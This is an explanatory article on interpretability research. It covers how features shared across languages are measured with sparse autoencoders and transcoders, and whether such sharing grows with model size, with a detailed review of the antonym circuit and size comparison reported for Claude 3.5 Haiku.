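# How features shared across languages and modalities change with language model size

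## Background: what features are and what is claimed about model size

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text. Most learn from many human languages and computer code, and many also accept images or audio. Researchers have found signals inside these networks, which they call features, that respond to a concept in more than one form. For instance, a feature for smallness can be active whether the word is English, French or Chinese.

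This sharing may depend on the model's size. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that its commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku shares more than twice the proportion of its features between languages as a smaller model does. Most detailed studies of multilingual models use small ones. If sharing grows with size, languages are more separate in the models those studies describe than in the models people use every day.

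### From tokens to activations

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words, word fragments or special characters. It converts each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The numbers at any point in this process are called the model's activations.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and each layer of a transformer has two parts. Attention moves information from one token position to another. The MLP block (short for multi-layer perceptron) then transforms the information within each position. Neither part overwrites the vector it receives. Each adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write in essentially this form:

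$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + a_\ell + m_\ell$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$, $a_\ell$ is what attention added at that layer, and $m_\ell$ is what the MLP block added. The residual stream after any layer is therefore the original token vector plus everything the layers so far have added. After the last layer, a final matrix converts this vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The model outputs a likely token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

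An English sentence and its Chinese translation share almost no tokens, so any similarity between their activations must be learned rather than a result of shared spelling. Similar activations for English and French are weaker evidence of learning, because those languages share an alphabet and many word fragments.

### What a feature is

Looking for concepts in single neurons, the individual units of an MLP block, mostly fails because a typical neuron responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, meaning that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons and so has to spread each concept over many of them. This is possible because a space with a thousand dimensions has only a thousand mutually perpendicular directions but has room for vastly more that are almost perpendicular. Concepts stored along those directions interfere only a little, provided few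 are active at once.

On this view, a feature is a direction in a model's activations that tends to be active when a particular concept or pattern is present. Barez and colleagues treat this idea as a useful approximation. Researchers have used single directions to detect and alter many concepts, but they have also found representations that are curved or otherwise nonlinear. Superposition also remains a hypothesis.

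Nobody hands researchers a list of these directions. The standard way to find them is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, using this reconstruction:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

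The vector $x$ is the model's activation at one token, and $\hat{x}$ is the autoencoder's approximation of it. $F$ is the number of features in the dictionary, also called its width. Each $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $f_i(x)$ is how strongly that feature is active, which is zero for nearly all features on any one token. The constant vector $b$ is an offset. Training penalises both error in $\hat{x}$ and total feature activity, so the autoencoder tends to reconstruct each activation from few features.

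Templeton and colleagues trained three autoencoders on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations. Many features responded to the same concept in different languages. Some, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge, also responded to images, even though the autoencoders were trained only on text.

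The three dictionaries had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. Roughly 2, 35 and 65 percent of these, respectively, never fired in a sample of ten million tokens. That leaves about 1 million, 2.7 million and 12 million working features, all from one layer of one model. The number of features a study finds therefore depends heavily on the chosen dictionary width, which complicates comparisons between models.

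### From features to computation

A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one point in the network but doesn't show how the model computed them. To study that computation, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) used a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), which is related to the sparse autoencoder but predicts the outputs of the MLP blocks. Each CLT feature takes input from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and every later one. A concept that persists through ten layers can then appear as one feature instead of ten near-copies.

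With the transcoder in place of the MLP blocks, researchers can follow a computation feature by feature. They map it in an attribution graph, which shows which features influenced each other and the output on one prompt. The full graph can have millions of connections, so researchers prune it to the parts that matter most.

In an 18-layer test model, the substitute built with the largest transcoder predicted the same next token as the original on about half of a set of prompts that excluded easy cases. For a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues make the outputs match exactly by adding correction terms and reusing the original model's attention patterns. The two systems may still compute those outputs differently, and the attribution graph does not show why attention moved information where it did. The graph is therefore best read as a hypothesis to test on the original model.

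Three simpler techniques come up throughout the literature on multilingual models.

The logit lens applies the model's output matrix to the activations of a middle layer to show which words they most closely match. A researcher can feed in Chinese text and check whether English words score highly in the middle layers. The method assumes that these layers store information in the same format the output layer uses. Even when a word is readable in a middle layer, it may not affect the model's answer.

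Activation patching copies an internal activation from one run of a model into another to see how it affects the output. If copying an activation from a French prompt into a run on a Chinese prompt changes the Chinese answer to match the French prompt's subject, the activation carried that subject in a form the model can use in both languages.

Steering adds or subtracts a feature's direction while the model runs. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features. The model's answer changed from Austin to Sacramento.

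### Where shared features sit

Studies of multilingual models often report roughly the same layout. Early layers are tied to the words of the input, middle layers are more shared between languages, and late layers are tied to the language of the output. This makes sense because the first layers must assemble fragments into words, and the last must choose tokens in a particular language. Lindsey and colleagues found this layout in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

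Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, found the same pattern in much smaller models. They trained 12-layer models with about 177 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, then scored each transcoder feature by how evenly its activity was spread across the five languages. Scores were low in the early layers, rose sharply in the middle and fell again towards the output. This pattern held whether English made up 90 percent or 20 percent of the training data, and it also appeared in Meta's Llama-3.2-1B, which has about a billion parameters.

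This layout did not appear in Harrasse and colleagues' 4-layer models of about 68 million parameters, where all layers scored about the same. They suggest that the layout needs a minimum model size. That may be right, but the smaller models also had a third of the layers and were trained on simple children's stories instead of web text, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of size.

Some larger models don't fit the three-part picture either. *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that in two models from the Chinese Qwen family, the shared fraction rises steadily with depth and doesn't decline in the late layers. In Google's Gemma, about 90 percent of features are shared from the start. The three-part picture is still a decent first guess about an unfamiliar model. The layers a study samples will affect how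 much sharing it finds.

### Three claims about size

The statement that sharing grows with model size can mean at least three things:

- Number: larger models have more shared features.
- Fraction: a larger proportion of their features is shared.
- Reliance: larger models depend more on shared features when they compute an answer.

People often confuse claims about shared features with claims about shared computation. Anthropic's public summary states that "shared circuitry increases with model scale", which sounds like a claim about how the model computes, but the evidence it gives is a proportion of features. In the technical paper, Lindsey and colleagues report the finding as a fraction.

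The number of shared features can rise while the fraction falls. Suppose a small model has 1,000 features, 300 of them shared, and a large one has 10,000, 2,000 of them shared. The large model has almost seven times as many shared features, but they make up 20 percent of its total instead of 30. This could happen if a large model had room for many details peculiar to one language, such as its idioms, puns and spelling variants. The claim about number is the least informative of the three, because a model that represents more concepts will probably have more features of every kind, and the count also depends on dictionary width.

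A feature can be active without affecting the answer, so having shared features is different from relying on them. When Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku one question in three languages, 20 of the 27 features they had labelled multilingual were active every time, but only 10 of the 27 survived pruning in all three attribution graphs. There is some evidence that larger models rely less on shared features. *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance* (2025) reports that the middle layers of larger models tend to favour answers in the language of the question, while smaller models work more in a common space. A large model could therefore have a high fraction of shared features and still rely on language-specific ones for much of its answering.

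Which claim is true matters in practice. A developer might find a feature for fraud in English text and want to use it to monitor a chatbot. If a high fraction of features are shared, there is a good chance this one will also fire on fraud in Korean. Even then, suppressing the feature will change the model's behaviour in Korean only if the model relies on it when answering in Korean.

"Size" here means the number of parameters, but larger models often also train on more data, and training alone can increase sharing. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) followed BLOOM-1B, a multilingual model with about a billion parameters, through its training and found that the overlap between languages generally grew. Comparing a small, lightly trained model with a large, heavily trained one would therefore mix the effect of size with the effect of training.

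### Why the evidence comes from small models

All the methods above, from sparse autoencoders to steering, need direct access to a model's activations. Outside researchers can get this access for open models, whose parameters anyone can download, but not for commercial ones such as Claude. Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic did not disclose the size of Claude 3 Sonnet, and Anthropic's summary does not name the smaller model in its comparison.

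Cost narrows the choice further. A cross-layer transcoder needs a separate set of weights for every pair of an earlier and a later layer, so its size grows with roughly the square of the model's depth, and also with the square of the residual stream's width. By the formula that Barez and colleagues give, going from 12 layers to 24 and doubling the width makes the transcoder about 14 times larger. They put the cost for Gemma-2-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, at about 3,844 hours of computing on Nvidia's H100 chips, and call the method intractable for frontier models. (Anthropic did train one with 30 million features on Claude 3.5 Haiku, so the barrier is lower for a company with its own model and a large computing budget.)

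Shared tools reinforce the habit of studying small models. *The Residual Stream*, the blog of the interpretability research platform Neuronpedia, offers ready-made transcoders for small open models such as Llama 3.2 1B, and a researcher who can download one has little reason to use thousands of GPU-hours training another. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, chose four models partly for their prominence in the field. The largest was Llama-3.1 8B and the smallest was GPT-2 Small, with 117 million parameters. *MIB* notes that GPT-2 Small, which the field has studied extensively, may work by qualitatively different mechanisms from larger models.

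In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) describes a sampling problem in interpretability research. Researchers examine a handful of models and want to draw conclusions about language models in general, but no one has worked out what a representative sample would be. As a simple test case, he studied attention components that focus on the immediately preceding token, in models of 14 million to 410 million parameters. These components emerged at a similar point in training at every size, which is encouraging for research on small models, but they appeared somewhat earlier and became stronger in the larger models.

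If shared features behave similarly, a study of a small model could correctly find that they exist and roughly where they are in the model, but underestimate how common they are. Harrasse and colleagues warn that their own findings may not apply to models above 10 billion parameters. If the fraction of shared features does grow with model size, small-model studies will tend to make languages look more separate than they are in large models.

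## How sharing between languages is defined and measured

Whether larger models share more of their features across languages depends partly on what counts as sharing. Researchers measure it in several ways, and the same model can look highly multilingual by one measure but barely so by another.

### Shared does not mean abstract

Four terms are easy to run together:

- A shared feature is active for the same content in two or more languages.
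- A language-specific feature is active mainly in one language or script.
- A language-independent feature is active about equally often in every language tested, given equivalent texts.
- An abstract feature is active when a particular meaning is present, however the text expresses it, and inactive when that meaning is absent.

A feature can be shared between languages without being language-independent. In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne (2026) collected features of Google's Gemma 3 27B that were active on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, and whose automatic labels described content. At layer 53, late in the model, these features failed to fire on an English rewording 7 percent of the time and on a Serbian translation 30 percent of the time. They missed Serbian in Cyrillic script more often than the same words in Latin script. When Karne checked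 60 misses by hand, the labelled concept was at least partly present in only 58 percent of the sentences. Many of the labels were therefore too narrow or wrong, and not every miss was a failure to recognise the concept.

A feature can also be language-independent without being abstract. *LangFIR* (Wong, Sajjad and Siddique, 2026) describes a feature in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B that is active on 88 percent of tokens. It will be active on almost any sentence and its translation, but its activity gives almost no information about what they mean. Another feature in the paper responds to headings and punctuation.

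Wong and colleagues also tested how common such features are. They took the features that were active in every one of 100 sentences in a language, then gave the model sequences of random tokens. Nearly all of those features were also active in every random sequence, and removing them left fewer than five per language. A feature for smallness would not be active in all 100 sentences, so the comparison would exclude it, and the result doesn't show that most shared features are meaningless. But a test that counts a feature as shared whenever it fires in every language will include many features that respond to punctuation and whitespace.

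### The overlap score

The most direct measure compares a text with its translation. If $F(s)$ is the set of features active on text $s$, the overlap score for texts $s$ and $t$ is

$$J(s,t) = \frac{|F(s) \cap F(t)|}{|F(s) \cup F(t)|}$$

The score runs from 0 (no features in common) to 1 (identical sets). If two texts each activate 20 features and have 10 in common, the score is 10 shared features divided by 30 distinct features, or 0.33, even though half of each text's features are shared.

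Always-on features raise the score for any two texts, so the score needs a baseline from unrelated texts in the same pair of languages. Karne used 300 professionally translated sentences and paired each English one with a Russian paraphrase and with an unrelated Russian sentence of similar length. Across the layers of Gemma 3 27B, the score averaged 0.39 for the paraphrases and 0.13 for the unrelated sentences. At one middle layer, a text activated about 22 features on average. Two sets of that size would share 12 or 13 features at a score of 0.39 and about five at 0.13.

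English sentences and their English paraphrases scored only 0.63, so a perfect score of 1 isn't a realistic ceiling. A score of 0.39 is about halfway between the scores for unrelated text and for English paraphrases.

The baseline has to match the languages being compared. *One Language, Two Scripts* (Karne, 2026) found a baseline of 0.28 between the two Serbian scripts but 0.19 between Serbian and English.

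It also matters where in the text researchers look. Karne counted the features active at the last token. Taking each feature's maximum over the whole sentence instead pushed the scores close to 1, which left no room to tell related texts from unrelated ones. Longer passages make this worse because they give every feature more chances to fire. (Anthropic checked for an effect of text length in its own comparison.)

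With a good baseline, the overlap score shows that a model represents the same content similarly in two languages, but it doesn't identify the concepts involved.

### How the correction can reverse a result

There is no single way to correct for the baseline. Consider two invented models:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap on translations | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Overlap on unrelated text | 0.14 | 0.05 |
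| Difference | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Ratio | 2.4 | 4.0 |

Model A has more sharing when measured by difference, but model B has more when measured by ratio. If B is the larger model, two researchers could reach opposite conclusions from the same four measurements: one using the ratio could report that sharing grows with size, and one using the difference could report that it shrinks.

One way to choose is to ask what the baseline consists of. Suppose it comes entirely from features that are active on every text, and each text activates 100 features. In model A, translations then have about 50 features in common and unrelated texts about 25. Removing those 25 from both texts leaves 25 shared features out of 125, a score of 0.20. The same steps for model B leave about 24 out of 157, or 0.15. On this assumption, model A shares more between languages than model B.

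The assumption may be wrong, since unrelated sentences can also overlap because both come from news reports or both end in a full stop. The ratio is unstable when the baseline is small. If B's true baseline were 0.03 instead of 0.05, its ratio would rise from 4.0 to 6.7. A claim about the effect of model size is therefore hard to judge without the raw scores for both models.

Another approach is to give common features less weight from the start. Yang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching*, multiplied each feature's activity by

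$$\text{weight}(f) = \max\left(0,\ \log \frac{N}{1 + n_f}\right)$$

where $N$ is the number of items in a collection and $n_f$ is the number on which feature $f$ is active. A feature that is active on everything gets a weight of zero.

A test of the weights on Gemma 2 9B matched terms in other languages to their English counterparts, where a score of 1 meant the correct match always ranked first. Without the weights, the scores were 0.40 for Chinese, 0.25 for Russian and 0.23 for Arabic. With them, all three were between 0.72 and 0.77. The features already carried the meaning, but common features obscured it when the weights weren't used.

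### Entropy over languages

The overlap score describes pairs of texts, while the evenness score that Harrasse and colleagues gave their transcoder features describes one feature at a time. It is the entropy of the feature's activity over languages, scaled to run from 0 to 1:

$$H(f) = -\frac{1}{\log L} \sum_{l=1}^{L} p_l(f) \log p_l(f)$$

Here $L$ is the number of languages, and $p_l(f)$ is the proportion of the text sequences activating feature $f$ that are in language $l$. With five languages, a feature active equally often in all of them scores 1, and one active only in Chinese scores 0. A feature active equally often in two languages and inactive in the rest scores 0.43.

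This measure needs no translations, only equal amounts of text in each language, and it works well for mapping where multilingual features are in a model. But it can't distinguish an abstract feature from one that is nearly always active. The feature that is active on 88 percent of tokens would probably score close to 1. So could a feature that responds to different things in different languages, such as one for the letters "die", which are a verb in English and an article in German.

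Averaging over a layer can make this worse. Harrasse and colleagues weighted each feature's score by how often the feature was active, so their layer averages mainly describe frequent features. A feature active on 88 percent of tokens would count 88 times as much as one active on 1 percent.

### Cosine similarity

A researcher can also compare the model's activations directly, with no dictionary of features. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, with 1 meaning exactly the same. Let $h_\ell(s)$ be the activation at layer $\ell$ for text $s$, $t$ its translation and $u$ an unrelated text in the translation's language. The corrected similarity is

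$$\Delta_\ell = \text{mean}\,\cos\big(h_\ell(s), h_\ell(t)\big) - \text{mean}\,\cos\big(h_\ell(s), h_\ell(u)\big)$$

*The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) applied this to 5,260 English sentences and their Chinese translations in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The models represented translations more similarly than unrelated sentences, especially in the middle layers. This held even for BLOOM, which has no dominant training language.

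The baseline is essential because activations for all texts tend to share a few strong directions. Suppose one common direction accounts for 90 percent of every vector's squared length. Two unrelated texts would have a similarity of about 0.9, and a perfect translation could add only 0.1. If the common direction accounted for half, a perfect translation could add 0.5. A larger $\Delta_\ell$ in one model may therefore mean only that its common direction is weaker. Removing the strongest common direction helps. Yang and colleagues found that it raised the Chinese matching score for raw activations in Gemma 2 9B from 0.65 to 0.76.

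Cosine similarity avoids the choices that go into a feature dictionary, which is an advantage when comparing models. But it gives only one number for the whole activation, so it can't show whether two texts share many concepts weakly or a few strongly, or what proportion of their features they share.

### Causal tests

None of these measures shows that the model uses what its languages have in common. To test that, researchers can repeat the kind of swap that turned Austin into Sacramento, but with features found in one language and a prompt in another. In the notation of the previous section, the swap is

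$$x' = x - f_i(x)\, d_i + c\, d_j$$

Feature $i$ stands for the original concept, feature $j$ for its replacement, and $c$ sets the replacement's strength. If a researcher finds "small" and "hot" features in English text and swaps them during a French prompt about the opposite of small, the answer should change to the French word for cold. A simple score is

$$E = P(y \mid \text{matched swap}) - P(y \mid \text{control swap})$$

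where $y$ is the predicted new answer and the control inserts an unrelated feature at the same strength. The control matters because any large change to the activations can disturb the output.

Wu and colleagues intervened in a similar way on whole activations instead of single features. Changes based on English had predictable effects on the models' outputs for other languages and other types of input.

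Deleting a feature is a weaker test of shared meaning than swapping one. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025) suppressed features shared by 15 languages in Llama 3.2 1B. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose by about 2 to 8 percent in all 15. Strengthening the same features mostly made predictions worse too. The model evidently depends on these features, but they may not represent meaning, since deleting a whitespace feature might have the same effect. A swap that produces the right new answer is much harder to explain without shared meaning.

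Deleting features is better suited to checking that they are language-specific. When Wong and colleagues removed the top two language-specific features per layer for Portuguese or German, prediction became substantially worse only in that language. Removing the top two for English barely affected prediction, possibly because information about English is spread over many features.

A successful swap is the best evidence that a model relies on a shared feature, but only for the prompts tested. It doesn't show how common such features are. A failed swap is harder to interpret, because other features may carry the same information.

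### Why one study found only 503 shared features

Andrylie and colleagues also counted shared features in Llama 3.2 1B. They used sparse autoencoders with 131,072 features for each of the model's 16 layers, or about 2.1 million in total. Their method, SAE-LAPE, found 503 features shared between languages and 540 specific to one language. The shared features are about 0.02 percent of the total, which makes sharing seem very rare.

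The selection rule explains the number. For each feature $j$ and language $k$, they calculated $p_j^k$, the proportion of tokens on which the feature is active. The rule then has two steps:

1. Keep a feature only if, in at least one language, it is active on more than 10 percent of tokens and in at least 98 percent of the example texts.
2. Assign the feature to every language where $p_j^k$ is at least half of its highest value in any language.

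A feature assigned to one language is language-specific, and a feature assigned to two or more is shared. Suppose a feature is active on 20 percent of Spanish tokens, 12 percent of Portuguese tokens and 8 percent of French tokens. If a language must reach at least 50 percent of the highest rate to count, the feature is shared between Spanish and Portuguese. Lowering the cut-off to 40 percent would add French.

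The first step removes nearly all features. These autoencoders allow only 32 active features per token, so the average feature is active on about one token in 4,000, and at most 320 features per layer could be active on a tenth of the tokens in any one language. The count was therefore bound to be tiny compared with two million, however much the model shared between languages. A feature for bridges or for smallness would almost certainly fail, because few collections of text mention either in 98 percent of their examples.

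The other two million features are therefore unclassified, not language-specific. Of the 1,043 that passed, 48 percent were shared. Neither figure can be compared with an overlap score, which counts whichever features are active on a particular pair of texts. A rare feature for bridges contributes to the overlap score whenever a sentence mentions a bridge, but it never enters the SAE-LAPE count.

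Among the frequent features, those shared by two to eight languages were mostly in the middle and late layers, while those shared by nine or more were mostly in the early and middle layers. The term "shared" covers both groups, although a feature common to Spanish and Portuguese is very different from one common to all 15 languages.

The label "language-specific" needs care because the rule for assigning it is based on how often a feature is active, not how strongly. One feature classed as Turkish responds more strongly to verb endings in Romance languages. Another, classed as Korean, has an automatically generated description about King Sejong and the invention of the Korean alphabet. To meet the rule, this feature must be active in nearly every Korean example, so the description can only fit its strongest activations.

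### How the dictionary changes the result

Every measure based on features also depends on the dictionary used. Karne repeated the overlap measurements on Gemma 3 27B after widening the dictionary from about 16,000 features to 262,000. All the scores fell by a similar amount, but their order and their pattern across layers stayed nearly the same. Karne attributes the drop to sparser activity in the wider dictionary. Finer distinctions may also contribute. A wide dictionary may have separate features for kings and palaces where a narrow one has a single feature for royalty, so a translation can activate a slightly different set of features from the original text.

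Dictionary width complicates comparisons between models of different sizes. If a small and a large model are given dictionaries of the same width, the large model's dictionary may be coarser relative to what the model represents, which could inflate its measured overlap between languages. Widening the dictionary along with the model could lower that overlap. A convincing comparison would therefore repeat the measurement at several widths.

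The activation threshold sets how strongly a feature must respond to count as active. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) uses Gemma dictionaries that have a learned threshold for each feature, and Qwen and Llama dictionaries that keep only a fixed number of the strongest features, so "active" means different things in different model families. In Karne's Gemma data, about 12 percent of active features were within 10 percent of their threshold, so raising the thresholds by 10 percent would exclude them. If a shared feature responds more weakly in a rarer language, a higher threshold will make it look absent there and therefore language-specific.

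Measured sharing also depends on the languages in the dictionary's training text. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) argues that dictionaries trained only on English poorly represent, or lose, shared features and features of rarer languages. The net bias could go either way, because losing shared features makes languages look more separate, while losing language-specific ones makes them look more alike.

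Andrylie and colleagues' dictionary was trained on text that was 74 percent English, with the rest in German, French, Spanish and Italian. Those five languages nevertheless had the fewest language-specific features. Andrylie and colleagues suggest that abundant English text produces finer features that are each active less often, and such features would fail the 10 percent rule. Harrasse and colleagues avoided this imbalance by training their transcoders on equal amounts of text in five languages. The public dictionaries for Gemma 2 were trained mainly on English.

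## The antonym circuit and the size comparison in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The claim that sharing grows with size comes from the study of Claude 3.5 Haiku that Lindsey and colleagues published in March 2025. They compared the feature overlap between translated paragraphs in Haiku and in a smaller model. They also traced how Haiku answers one question in three languages. The trace doesn't address size, but it shows what shared features do inside a commercial model, which an overlap score cannot.

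### One question in three languages

The model received the unfinished sentence *The opposite of "small" is* in English, French and Chinese, each time followed by an opening quotation mark. It answered "large" in English, "grand" in French and the equivalent word in Chinese.

Lindsey and colleagues divide the task into an operation (finding an antonym), an operand (the word "small") and an output language. The attribution graphs for the three prompts have the same outline:

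1. In the early layers, the model assembles the words of the prompt. The French "contraire" arrives as two tokens, "contr" and "aire", which the model combines before its more abstract features respond.
2. Features for smallness become active on the word for "small". In the middle layers, a group of antonym features becomes active at the last token. Both groups respond in many languages.
3. Together, these groups lead to activity in "say large" features, which favour words for large size in several languages.
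4. In parallel, features that track the language of the text, such as one for an opening quotation mark in French, activate features for saying "large" in that language. Those features select the word.

Shared features thus compute the meaning of the answer, and language-specific features determine the word that expresses it. The French and Chinese quotation-mark features are separate but have the same function in their respective languages. English is a partial exception, since the shared "say large" features promote English words more directly than words in other languages.

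### Changing one part at a time

If this account is right, it should be possible to change the operation, the operand or the language and leave the rest of the task intact. Lindsey and colleagues tested this with feature swaps in the original model. For one pair of features at one layer, the change is essentially

$$x' = x + (m-1)\,f_i\,d_i + c\,f_j^{*}\,d_j$$

Here $f_i$ is the normal activity of the feature to suppress, and $f_j^{*}$ is the activity of its replacement on the prompt where the researchers found it. The numbers $m$ and $c$ set the strengths. Setting $m = 0$ removes the original feature, and setting $c = 1$ adds the replacement at its natural level. The table gives the strengths the researchers used and the model's new answers, with Chinese words translated.

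| Swap | Location of the features | $m$ | $c$ | English prompt | French prompt | Chinese prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym to synonym | Middle layers, last token | −5 | 6 | "little" | "minuscule" | "tiny" in Chinese |
| Small to hot | Early layers, word for "small" | −0.5 | 1.5 | "cold" | "froid" | "cold" in Chinese |
| Language | First few layers, last token | −5 | 6 | "big" in Chinese | "big" in English | "grand" in French |

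The synonym features came from an English prompt asking for a synonym of "small", yet they produced a suitable synonym in all three languages. Activity in the "say large" features fell to 20 percent of its normal level or less, while activity in the features for smallness didn't change, so the model still represented "small" but gave a synonym instead of an antonym.

The heat features also came from an English prompt. When these features replaced the ones for small size, the model gave the opposite of "hot" in the language of the question. The language swap changed the language of the answer but kept its meaning.

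For the synonym swap, Lindsey and colleagues set the synonym features to 6 times their natural activity. The answer began to change at about 4 times. This threshold was similar in all three languages, which fits a shared mechanism. If features found in English suited the French computation poorly, the French prompt should have needed a higher multiple.

Ameisen and colleagues suspect that such strengths are necessary because their interventions capture each mechanism incompletely. Forcing features far outside their usual range could also make the model behave in ways it normally wouldn't. However, a general disturbance is unlikely to explain the results, because the language swap used the same strengths as the synonym swap and changed the answer in a different and equally predictable way.

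The results may still be best cases, because Ameisen and colleagues typically tried an intervention at a range of layers and used the layer where it had the largest effect.

### Gaps in the account

The three computations are similar but not identical. Of the 27 multilingual features, 20 were active on every prompt but only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs.

Pruning may account for part of the drop from 20 to 10. With the default settings that Ameisen and colleagues describe, pruning keeps the features responsible for roughly 80 percent of the influence on the output. A feature just above the cut-off in English and just below it in Chinese would appear in only the English graph, even though the model used it in both languages.

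A more serious gap is that the attribution graph can't explain the circuit's central step, turning "small" into "large". The antonym features seem to do this by changing attention patterns, which attribution graphs treat as fixed. Lindsey and colleagues present this as a kind of counterexample to their own method. The synonym swap shows that the antonym features control this step, but not how.

The cross-layer transcoder may also simplify the steps it does capture. *Cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful* describes a toy model whose workings were known. The transcoder trained on that model could replace a chain of several steps with a sum of one-step paths that produced the same behaviour, and the usual penalties on feature activity could encourage this.

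Ameisen and colleagues found a similar simplification when they gave a language model the analogy *Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:* to complete. Transcoders trained separately on each layer produced a path through seven steps of Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version collapsed into features at the first layer. The antonym circuit could likewise have more steps than its diagram shows. The swaps are more reliable evidence because the original model produced the changed answers.

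In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas through the MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, without using a transcoder. They found small groups of neurons for steps such as mapping a city to its state, and steering those neurons changed the output. This gives some support to circuit tracing in general, but it doesn't confirm the antonym circuit in Haiku.

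It is also unclear how typical the antonym circuit is. Lindsey and colleagues gained satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they present their cases as proof that certain mechanisms exist, not as a representative sample.

Three more prompts were also examined in English, French and Chinese, about the colour of aubergines, the capital of Peru and the chemical symbol for gold. A few features active in all three languages made up 0.8 to 2.6 percent of the nodes in each graph, but between 10 and 58 percent of the paths ran through them, so in the weakest case 90 percent of the paths bypassed them. The gold prompt is also a less demanding test because its answer is "Au" in every language.

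Anthropic suggests in its public summary that Claude can learn something in one language and apply it in another. Shared features make that plausible, but the experiments only examined knowledge the model already had. A direct test would be to teach a model a new fact in one language and ask about it in another.

### The comparison with a smaller model

To estimate how common shared features are, Lindsey and colleagues moved from single prompts to paragraphs on a wide range of topics, which Claude translated into French and Chinese. They recorded every feature active anywhere in each text. They then calculated the overlap score for each combination of paragraph, language pair and layer, using unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages as the baseline.

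In this procedure, Haiku had more overlap than a smaller model did, especially between English and Chinese and between French and Chinese. Both models had more overlap between English and French than between the other two pairs, and the gap between the models was smaller for that pair.

The difference between language pairs suggests that the larger model may have gained mainly in more abstract sharing, since similar spelling can explain little of the overlap with Chinese.

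Alternatively, the smaller model may have been bad at Chinese. A model that has learned little Chinese will have few concepts to share between Chinese and English, whatever its capacity. Telling these explanations apart would require a measure of how well each model handles Chinese, which Lindsey and colleagues don't report.

The "more than twice" figure comes from Anthropic's public summary. The technical paper shows the result as curves across the layers and doesn't give a ratio. The summary doesn't specify which layers or language pairs the figure covers, or whether it is corrected for the baseline.

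Subtracting the baseline score for unrelated paragraphs could change whether the ratio exceeds two. For example, if Haiku scored 0.25, the smaller model scored 0.15, and unrelated paragraphs scored 0.07 in both, the raw ratio would be 1.7. Subtracting the baseline would leave 0.18 and 0.08, a ratio of 2.25.

The phrase "proportion of its features" can also mislead, because the score covers only the features active on a given pair of texts, not the whole dictionary. The labels on the chart's vertical scale stop at 0.3. If two paragraphs each activate the same number of features, a score of 0.3 means that about 46 percent of the features active on one are also active on the other. Haiku could therefore have twice the overlap of the smaller model even if about half the features active on a paragraph are inactive on its translation.

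### Differences other than size

The chart's legend labels the comparison model a "smaller 18L model", which is almost certainly 18L, the 18-layer research model on which Ameisen and colleagues tested their method. They disclose more about the transcoders than about the models. In the table, pretraining means the initial training on large amounts of text, and fine-tuning means later training that shapes how the model responds.

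| | 18L | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Layers | 18 | Not disclosed |
| Training | Pretraining only | Pretraining and fine-tuning |
| Features in largest transcoder | 10 million | 30 million |
| Training text for that transcoder | About 3 billion tokens | About 16 billion tokens |
| Average active features per token | 88 | 235 |
| Reconstruction error | About 11.5% | 21.7% |

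Readers therefore can't tell how much larger Haiku is, or whether the two models learned from the same mix of languages. Ameisen and colleagues also trained several transcoders of different widths on 18L, and the description of the comparison doesn't specify which one was used.

Differences between the transcoders could have made the measured gap between the models too small or too large. If the comparison used the largest transcoder for each model, Haiku's had three times as many features. Karne's measurements on Gemma suggest that a wider dictionary lowers overlap, so the true gap would be larger than measured. But Haiku's transcoder also had nearly twice the reconstruction error, which suggests that its features may be too coarse for the model. That would inflate Haiku's overlap.

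A transcoder can also split one concept into several features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them, and features seemed to become less general as the transcoder grew. Similar splitting could happen across languages. One model's transcoder might learn a single feature for smallness while another's learns separate ones for English and Chinese text, even if the two models treat the languages alike.

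Lindsey and colleagues therefore describe the generalisation they detect as only a lower bound. But the measured gap between the models could be larger than the true gap if splitting hides more sharing in 18L than in Haiku.

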